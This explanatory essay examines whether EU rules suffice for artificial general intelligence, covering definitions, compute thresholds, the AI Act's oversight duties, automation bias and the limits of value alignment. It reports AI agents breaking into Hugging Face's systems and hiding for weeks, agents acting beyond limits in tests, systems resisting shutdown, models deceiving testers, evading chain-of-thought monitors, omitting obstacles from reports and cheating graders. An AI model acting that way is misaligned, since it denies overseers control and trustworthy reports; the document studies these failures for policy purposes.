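# Global regulation of artificial general intelligence, and whether EU rules are enough

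## What AGI and trustworthy AI mean, and how rules come to bind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build one. Some of the harm such a system could do, such as a large cyberattack, would easily cross borders, so most governments would face the consequences of a technology that their own companies do not develop. The European Union's AI Act is a general law on AI that binds companies. Whether it is enough, or whether AGI needs global rules, depends partly on the technology and partly on how rules become binding.

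### What counts as AGI

AGI has no settled definition. *Appraising Regulatory Framework Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Under Digital Humanism* (Cheng and Gong, 2024) sets the conventional definition, a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, beside those of the leading developers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets a lower bar, requiring a system to outperform people in most economically relevant intellectual tasks. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, grades systems in six stages by how well they perform relative to people, and separately by how broad their abilities are. On that scale, the chess engine Stockfish counts as narrow AI even though it is far better than any human player. The chatbots of 2023 did many things poorly but were broad enough to count as early forms of AGI.

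One system could therefore be AGI for one company and fall well short for another. Something like this happened in September 2026, when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the audience to "the AGI era", while the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, called the model "proto-AGI". He saw a major advance in computer use, rapid learning and persistent reasoning, but no public evidence that Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, which is roughly OpenAI's own test.

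Superintelligence is the step beyond: an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every domain.

EU law avoids the argument by using neither word. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not compare models with humans. The Act uses a second term, "high-impact capabilities", for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. "Systemic risk" is the large-scale risk specific to such capabilities, for example to public health, public security or fundamental rights. An AGI could fall under these terms without any official having to rule that it was AGI, which seems an advantage given how much the definitions differ.

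Capabilities are hard to measure, however, so regulators also want something they can count. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one such operation on numbers of the kind computers use for decimals. A common rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

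training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the AI Act's initial threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take over 300 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand of them running at full speed would take about twelve days. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such training costs tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing models of this class.

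Compute is attractive to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it measures what goes into a model rather than its ability. If better methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations, more capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. The Commission has the power to update the threshold.

### How near AGI is

By late 2026 AI systems could do long pieces of technical work, though not dependably. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which the US company Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimate is about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For an 80% success rate, it is about 70 minutes. In November a newer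 Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The index combines tests of knowledge work, coding and science with some general tests, so it is better for ranking models than for judging how far they are from AGI. PYMNTS also reported that a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that OpenAI was restricting it to approved security customers.

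The case for forecasts that AGI will arrive soon rests largely on the speed of change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% chance of success has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that pace held from the 12 hours of February 2026, simple extrapolation would put the length at a full working month (about 167 hours) after roughly four more doublings, around the middle of 2027.

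Forecasts by prominent people in the field differ by decades. In the forecasts Cheng and Gong collected in 2024, Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected it by 2030 or 2031. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought it could take several decades or more unless people relaxed the criteria. Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, rejected the current notion of AGI as unrealistic because he does not think different kinds of intelligence can be ranked on one scale.

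The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. Performing any intellectual task a human can is a much higher bar than outperforming people in most economically relevant ones, and Ng's long forecast assumed that the criteria stayed strict. Forecasters also disagree about whether rapid gains on tests will lead to dependable work across whole occupations. Sceptics can cite the difference between 12 hours and 70 minutes in METR's figures, while the other side can cite the doubling time. The range of forecasts is a problem for lawmakers, because a treaty that would be early under one would be too late under another.

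### The EU's idea of trustworthy AI

The EU had a standard for good AI long before the AI Act. The Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines trustworthy AI as lawful (complying with applicable laws), ethical (respecting ethical principles and values), and robust (both technically and in its social environment). AI must meet all three conditions, since a system that complies with every statute can still be untrustworthy because it breaks easily or because the statutes have not caught up with it.

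The group turned these components into seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety, including a fallback plan for when something goes wrong
- privacy and data governance
- transparency, so that people know they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being, with future generations in view
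- accountability, through audits and accessible redress.

Human agency and oversight comes first in the list, although the group ranked none of the seven above the others. AI should leave people able to make their own informed decisions, and people should be able to supervise it. The guidelines offer three arrangements for this supervision. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in each decision. A human on the loop takes part in the design and then monitors the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decides whether and when to use it.

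In July 2020 the group added the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary checklist that organisations use to assess their own systems. Completing it does not lead to a certificate. *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance (2026)*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, draws on a European project called SHAPES, in which teams applied the checklist to AI tools for healthcare and ageing. The checklist worked well for recording who was responsible for what. But teams typically filled it in at one point in time while the tools kept changing, and the results depended heavily on the assessors' expertise and incentives. The preprint infers by analogy from these fairly modest systems that the same problems would grow with AGI. Nobody has tried the checklist on AGI, but the analogy is reasonable because a more autonomous system would change more between assessments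 and its developer would have more at stake in the answers.

### Oversight and alignment

Human oversight, in the broad sense, is any arrangement that lets people understand, correct or stop what an AI system does. It acts on the system from outside. A bank employee who reviews an AI system's loan decisions exercises oversight, and so does an engineer who can shut down a model mid-task.

Value alignment, the other safeguard on which much present policy rests, means making a system itself pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend it to have, mostly through the way developers train it. An aligned system would behave well even when nobody was watching. Alignment is distinct from ability. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that the model solved extremely hard problems but had great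 trouble working out what the user wanted. He added that it seemed very good at producing what an automated grader would reward, which might not match the user's intent. This is one reviewer's judgement of one model, but it illustrates how a competent system can pursue the wrong goal.

Oversight can catch a badly aligned system before it does damage, and good alignment matters most where overseers cannot follow what the system is doing. But both safeguards may weaken together as systems become more capable, and that possibility is the main reason to ask what enforceable public rules would add.

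### How a rule comes to bind

Most international texts on AI are non-binding, which means they record intentions or give advice but create no legal obligations. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, assembled 13 AI documents issued by the EU and international organisations between 2018 and 2025, and found that they were mainly guidelines and other non-binding instruments. The EU AI Act was the only regulation among them. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has the political commitment of 193 countries but places no legal duty on them. Non-binding texts can still shape later law. For example, the preamble to the EU AI Act (2024) recalls the expert group's seven requirements, while describing them as non-binding principles.

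The treaty is the main binding instrument between states, and it takes several steps to come into effect. States first negotiate a text. Signing it usually confirms only that the wording is final, and a state that signs may never go further. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote at home. In the United States, the president needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify. Many treaties with several parties enter into force only once a set number of states have ratified them. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases was adopted in 1997 and entered into force in 2005. If an AGI treaty adopted today took as long, it would enter into force after Altman's date for AGI.

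The last step is domestic law. Some treaties take effect directly in a country's courts. Others need an implementing statute, and if the legislature fails to pass one, the state can be in breach of its international obligations while nothing changes for companies in that country. States may also attach reservations that exclude or modify particular duties, unless the treaty forbids such reservations or they defeat its purpose.

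A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. A company that trains AI models normally has to follow its rules only when a state writes them into national law.

An EU regulation, by contrast, applies in every member state without national legislation to put it into effect, under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's founding treaties. As Golpayegani and colleagues explain, it binds everyone who operates on the EU single market, including private companies. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a regulation, so its duties on model developers bind them directly. The EU can do this because its member states agreed, by treaty, to let common institutions make law for them. No world body has comparable power over companies, so states would have to apply any global rule for AGI to them.

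### Six questions for comparing instruments

A regulation, a treaty and a voluntary pledge differ in so many ways that comparing them needs a fixed set of questions:

1. Who is bound? It may be states, companies or nobody.
2. When in a model's life does the rule apply? A rule can start with training, with a developer's own internal use of the model, or only with release to customers.
3. What does it require? Duties range from publishing information to stopping development.
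4. Who checks? A public authority with access to the developer's records can find things that a company's report on itself leaves out.
5. What follows a breach? Possible answers include fines, withdrawal of the model from the market, a finding by a court, or mere embarrassment.
6. Do the United States and China take part? Most of the leading developers are there, so a rule that neither country accepts would leave much of the frontier untouched.

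The 2019 guidelines are not binding. Their seven requirements are meant to apply throughout a system's life, and each organisation checks its own compliance. A breach has no consequences, and neither the United States nor China has any formal part in the guidelines.

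## Whether human oversight can keep AGI trustworthy

The 2019 guidelines listed human oversight first but left it voluntary. Article 14 of the AI Act makes it a legal duty, but only for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk because their use could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The deployer, the organisation using the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

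### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14(4), the provider must enable an overseer to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output
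- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The Act applies these only "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances", which leaves much to interpretation. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, analysed a near-final text of the article and found it uneven. The requirement for a stop button is specific, but the requirement for a proper understanding of a system's limits is vague. European standards bodies are to supply the detail, but in a dispute a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

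*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) sets out the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models alongside its rules for AI systems. Article 14, on human oversight, is not one of those duties. It would apply to an AGI model only once someone built the model into a high-risk system, so a developer that used the model purely for its own research would have no duties under it. Kyrychenko et al. also see a paradox in requiring human control over systems that are autonomous by nature.

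The duties do not apply yet either. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If METR's trend in task length holds, models will succeed at about half of month-long technical tasks before the earlier date.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

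Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. To do this, an overseer needs causal power (an available action that would avert the risk), epistemic access (knowing which action to take and when), self-control (being able to carry it through) and fitting intentions (wanting to do so). How fully an effective overseer must meet these conditions depends on the setting, and their examples include factory robots and university admissions software. AGI would make the conditions harder to meet because it could be faster and more capable than its overseer.

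Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or the consequences of its actions. A person who can only watch lacks it, and so does one whose stop button is broken. Speed can remove it too, since a fast system could take thousands of actions while its overseer was reading the first alert, and the button would then work too late. Developers can deal with speed by making the system wait for approval before its riskier steps, though this makes it somewhat less useful. Superior ability is harder to deal with, because a sufficiently capable system might keep people from stopping it. According to the news outlet Rudaw, scientists advising the United Nations reported in July 2026 that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, and that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control.

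Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, including what the system is doing and which intervention would help. People often oversee specialists who know more than they do. A hospital board can suspend a surgeon even if none of its members could perform the operation, but it relies on evidence that laypeople can understand, such as how many patients die. An overseer of AGI could do the same if results were visible and came quickly. If harm built up slowly, or the system's own account was the only evidence, the overseer would be judging work they could not follow.

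Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's attention wanders. Better AI makes this worse, because a more reliable system gives its overseer less to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that prolonged use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs. They also argue that developers of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, tell users to "review" and "double-check" the results but give them almost no means of doing so. Because this is a position paper that draws on earlier research into automation, it supports the general worry better than any estimate of how fast overseers would lose their skills.

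The last condition, fitting intentions, depends more on the overseer's employer than on the machine. A hiring manager who must also check a recruitment system for unfairness has two jobs that can conflict. An engineer whose company is racing to release a model faces a similar conflict when deciding whether to halt it. Article 14 deals with what people do and barely addresses their motives, although the Act's fines give companies some reason to comply. An overseer who worked for a public authority would at least avoid the commercial conflict.

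Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Someone whose job was to oversee an AGI but who could neither understand what it was doing nor stop it would therefore not be morally responsible for what it did.

### What happens when people review machines

Research on automation bias predates today's AI. In the work that Sterz and colleagues review, people relied on a machine's output instead of looking for information themselves. This is rational when the system is reliable, because people need their limited attention for other tasks. But after a long period without bad consequences, it can turn into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". People also make the opposite mistake of overriding correct outputs.

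In 2022 the researcher Ben Green used such findings to criticise policy. Green had analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which relied on human discretion as a safeguard, and thought they assumed, without examining it, that people can oversee algorithms. Wilson, Swana and colleagues report in *Humanwashing* (2026) that Green also argued the policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm because a person was nominally in charge. Wilson and colleagues find a similar incentive in EU data protection law, where some rights apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so adding even a passive human reviewer can take a decision outside those rights.

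The broadest experimental evidence they cite is a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred peer-reviewed studies. It compared people and AI working together with whichever did better alone. On average, the combination did significantly worse. It did better on tasks that involved creating something and worse on tasks that involved making decisions. Where the AI alone was better than the people, adding them lowered performance. Where the AI was not better, the combination outperformed both.

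If that pattern held for AGI, human review would usually make its decisions worse. But these studies measured average performance, and people want oversight of AGI mainly to prevent rare disasters. A reviewer who slightly lowered the quality of a million decisions but stopped one catastrophe would be worth having. We can't infer from these averages how often reviewers would prevent a catastrophe.

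Some designs do help. In one, the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance. If the set contains only one answer, the system accepts it automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues report that on certain tasks this led to more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely. Another method asks people to think about a case before seeing the machine's answer, which partly counters its influence but makes people like the system less.

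Even a good reviewer has difficulty with rare harms. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a reviewer catches 95% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a million actions, the reviewer would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

share of flags that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.0019

Only about 1 flag in 530 is correct, and five harmful actions go unnoticed. For half of the flags to be correct, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless actions, which is about 500 times fewer than in this example. These rates are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AGI. But a reviewer who has just dismissed 500 false alarms will find it harder to recognise a real one.

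### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets and where Mitchell and Ghosh work. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which had also reported in July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, and their activity extended to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

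Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity internally on 19 July. Some later agents went unnoticed for weeks, according to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026).

The companies disclosed limited damage. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but that the company had found no evidence of changes to its public models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents' underlying models kept running on OpenAI's computers throughout. OpenAI therefore still had the causal power to switch them off, but for weeks it did not know that it needed to.

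More reading might have helped. At 30 seconds each, 70,000 messages and files would take about 580 hours to read, or one eight-hour day for 73 people. A company of OpenAI's size could afford this, so the volume alone did not make oversight impractical. But the estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that 30 seconds is enough to understand a message that one agent wrote for another, and that the readers already know which messages to look at. If agents produced a hundred times as much, reading it all in a day would take more than 7,000 people.

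The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in its own tests and contained it. According to the Eurasia Review op-ed *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human maintainer refused it. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of staff noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' safety filters for cyber tasks were off, so the 8% is a poor guide to ordinary use. People can evidently stop today's agents quickly once they know about a problem, but detecting it takes longer.

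### What the UN panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September 2026. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or stop it. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system.

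The panel drew two lessons. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices while capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. The graver one is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals that nobody intended, and that such agents may knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security would do much to fix the first problem, but more capability can make the second worse. According to passages of the brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, ordinary AI errors often shrink as a system becomes more competent, but greater competence can make a system better at pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions.

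The panel warns about AGI without predicting a severe loss of control. It gives no probability or date for one, but it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. At the launch, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", The Straits Times reported in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. A leading company is known to have failed to control its agents for a time, and stopping them did not show that anyone could stop more capable ones.

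### Oversight by other means

Most of these difficulties arise when one person watches one system, and several proposals try to avoid that arrangement. The obvious way to handle the volume is AI-assisted review. In the example of the million actions, a second checker with the same error rates could examine the 50,090 flags. About 2,590 would remain, of which 1 in 29 would be correct. A third checker would leave about 211, of which 86 would be correct, and a person could study 211 cases properly. However, the three checks together would miss 14 harmful actions, while one reviewer would have missed five.

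AI-assisted review works only if the checkers make their mistakes independently. AI checkers built in similar ways could share blind spots, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doubts whether safeguards will still work once agents can understand and plan around them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has already fallen behind what AI systems can do. AI-assisted review would make oversight of present-day agents much cheaper. For AGI, people would also have to trust the checker, possibly on no better evidence than they had for trusting the agent.

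In another approach, the human sets limits before the agent acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of pieces of correspondence an hour. If she approved every reply, the agent would save her little time, but if she checked only overall patterns, she might not notice damage until it was done. So she writes down in advance the rules, constraints and values the agent must observe, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects its logs and reasons, and revises the instructions for the next round.

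Oversight planned in advance can fail if the overseer specifies the wrong limits, the technical system translates them badly, the agent does not comply, or the overseer's inspection misses what went wrong. With AGI, noncompliance is the most worrying of these, since logs and stated reasons are of little use if the agent conceals what it does. Baum and colleagues note that a manager can ask a human subordinate whether they see why something matters and correct a misunderstanding, whereas a conversation with an AI agent may leave its underlying dispositions unchanged. They propose planning in advance as a complement to intervention during use, but for AGI such planning would still depend heavily on alignment.

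The simplest advance control is deciding whether a system may run at all. The University of York describes this option for cases where people must establish that a system is safe, ethical and legal before it operates. This avoids the problem of speed because the system is not yet running, but it requires good evidence about how the system will behave and someone with the authority to refuse permission.

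That authority could belong to an institution. Green wanted evidence that people could oversee a system before any policy relied on that oversight, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the system. At the launch of the brief, panel member Qinghua Lu pointed out that aviation and medicine already depend on incident reports and independent scrutiny. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a risk management framework for AI with independent oversight, according to ITWeb.

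Outsiders currently see what companies choose to show them. After the Hugging Face incident, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating and wrote a 91-page report. OpenAI gave them access voluntarily, according to the newsletter Platformer. Public inspectors with a legal right of entry would not need the company's consent and would have less reason to play down their findings. But if the system were more capable than the inspectors, they would lack the same knowledge as everyone else, and a report written after the event comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

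Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, disputes the pessimism about control itself. In 2019 Bryson and Theodorou argued that the legal and technological problems of controlling AI were fairly well understood and that engineers could solve them. They thought the real difficulty was finding the political will to hold people accountable for the systems they build and use. Bryson (2026) again argues that people can keep control in *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary*, written for a NATO audience and especially concerned with military uses. She has also written that human oversight is only part of what is needed, because an AI system must also express its operators' intentions so that others can hold the operators to account.

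Bryson's position fits the panel's first lesson well, because if people at OpenAI overlooked basic security, the company failed and accountability is the right remedy. Her position fits the second lesson less well, because agents that adopt their own goals no longer express their operators' intentions. She first presented the chapter as a talk in May 2025, more than a year before the incident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who examined the incident concluded that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

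The two views lead to different enforceable rules. If control is feasible but companies neglect it, the law should require it and punish companies that don't comply. If control stops being feasible beyond some level of capability, a duty to appoint an overseer would achieve little, and the useful power would be to refuse permission to build or run the system.

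## Whether value alignment can replace public rules

There are at least five reasons to doubt that good alignment would make public rules unnecessary for an AGI that people could not reliably oversee. Some concern whether developers can achieve alignment and prove it. Others would apply even if alignment were perfect, because a system can do what one person wants at the expense of everyone else.

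If value alignment proved weak, that alone would not justify public rules, because rules can be weak too. Miskolczi observes in *Human futures in the age of Artificial General Intelligence* that many people who want to make AI safe by programming, conditioning or regulating it accept that all of these methods are limited at best.

### Outsiders cannot certify alignment

A capable AI model, unlike a bridge in a load test, may behave differently when it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests, an inspector would see about two failures instead of 20 and would report a failure rate of 0.2%.

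Rare failures are hard to rule out even when a model recognises no tests at all. If each test has an independent probability p of revealing a failure, the chance of seeing none in n tests is:

(1 − p)^n

An inspector would need about 30,000 tests with no failures to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Even then, the result would hold only if the tests resembled the conditions in which the model was later used.

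The problem seems to be growing in OpenAI's recent models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's safety report, which found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz infers from this that alignment has worsened, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. Outsiders have little evidence with which to dispute that inference.

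On the other hand, testing recently led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, before its planned launch in October 2026. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own testing, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. It also did worse on two safety evaluations, though The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name them.

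The cause may be the model's persistence, which customers want. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, found it hard to balance that persistence against staying within limits. An agent that keeps going despite obstacles will sometimes override deliberate restrictions.

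So the company's tests were good enough to change a commercial decision. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The safety report that Mowshowitz quotes found that this model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The newer model may well have met the company's standard comfortably, but OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests both times, so outsiders cannot independently confirm it.

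### What automated researchers could fix

The best recent evidence for optimism about alignment comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

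For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, received a score, and tried again. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions, and they could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A method failed if it significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

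The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 90% on an honesty test would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers took the geometric mean of the results from three to five tests for each failure, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero for that failure.

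Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top-ranked method for each failure also improved results on another test that the agents did not know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

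Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people proposed one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human proposals averaged 20%. This comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the humans could not. Anthropic puts the agents' best method on deception only 20% ahead of the best human one.

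The study's limits matter for AGI. The agents could improve only what a test already measured, and some dangerous failures may be too rare or too new for any test to exist. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. The reviewer and the cheating monitor were themselves Claude Opus 4.8, so they could have shared the agents' blind spots.

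*Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the same prospect, predicts that automated researchers will do a huge amount of useful work on evaluation. It treats scheming, where a system hides its real goals from its trainers, as a further difficulty that changes the analysis. The agents in Anthropic's study were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The results make it hard to argue that alignment is hopeless. Once somebody has defined a failure and can measure it, developers may soon be able to reduce it quickly and cheaply. The hidden test also suggests how certification could begin, with an outside body holding tests that the developer never sees. But the developer would have to give that body access to the model, and could refuse unless the law required it.

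### Whose values

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Anthropic's study defined social bias as letting a person's demographic group drive what a model writes. Most people would object to that in a job reference, but many would want it in medical advice when age or sex affects the risk. Anthropic acknowledges that the study did not measure political bias, and people would find it even harder to agree on a test for that.

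A developer might hope to settle such questions by asking the public. Suppose an AI assistant discovers that its user is probably committing a crime. There are three possible rules: it could report the user to the authorities, refuse to help any further, or continue as instructed. Three groups of equal size rank the rules like this:

| Group's main concern | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
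|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Report | Refuse | Continue |
| Privacy | Refuse | Continue | Report |
| Due process | Continue | Report | Refuse |

People who gave the third ranking don't want a machine to judge its user at all. If it must act on its suspicions, they would rather it sent the matter to a court than punished the user itself by refusing service.

When the rules are compared in pairs, Report beats Refuse, Refuse beats Continue, and Continue beats Report, each by two groups to one. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a problem the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

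The order of voting then decides the result. If the first vote is between Report and Refuse, Report wins and then loses to Continue. If the first vote is between Refuse and Continue, Refuse wins and then loses to Report. Whichever rule is left out of the first vote wins the second, so a developer who controlled the agenda could get any of the three rules even if each vote was fair.

This shows that "what the majority wants" may not exist, even when everyone has clear and sensible preferences. Cycles need not be common, though. If three voters each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 6%) would produce a cycle. Real opinions also tend to have more structure than random rankings. If the due-process group had ranked Refuse above Report, all three groups' rankings would have fit a single line from strict to lenient, and Refuse, the middle option,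 would have beaten both of the others.

A fair decision may still be possible in this example. People could agree in advance on a procedure, such as scoring the options, and accept the result. Legislatures face the same cycles as developers and still pass laws. They have the authority to choose a procedure on everyone's behalf, and voters can replace them. A company that trains its own answer into a model used by hundreds of millions of people has no such mandate.

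Defenders of alignment can reply that people agree on most of what matters. Hardly anyone wants an AI system to help build a biological weapon, and a developer could let users choose on contested questions. Letting users choose would work for the tone of a conversation or advice about religion, but not for the three rules above, because the victim of the crime is not the user.

### Aligned with the developer or the user

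A system can do exactly what its user intends and still harm other people. A landlord might want an AGI to find every lawful way of evicting tenants, and a company might want it to flood a public consultation with plausible objections. In both cases, aligning the AGI more closely with its user would make the outcome worse for everyone else.

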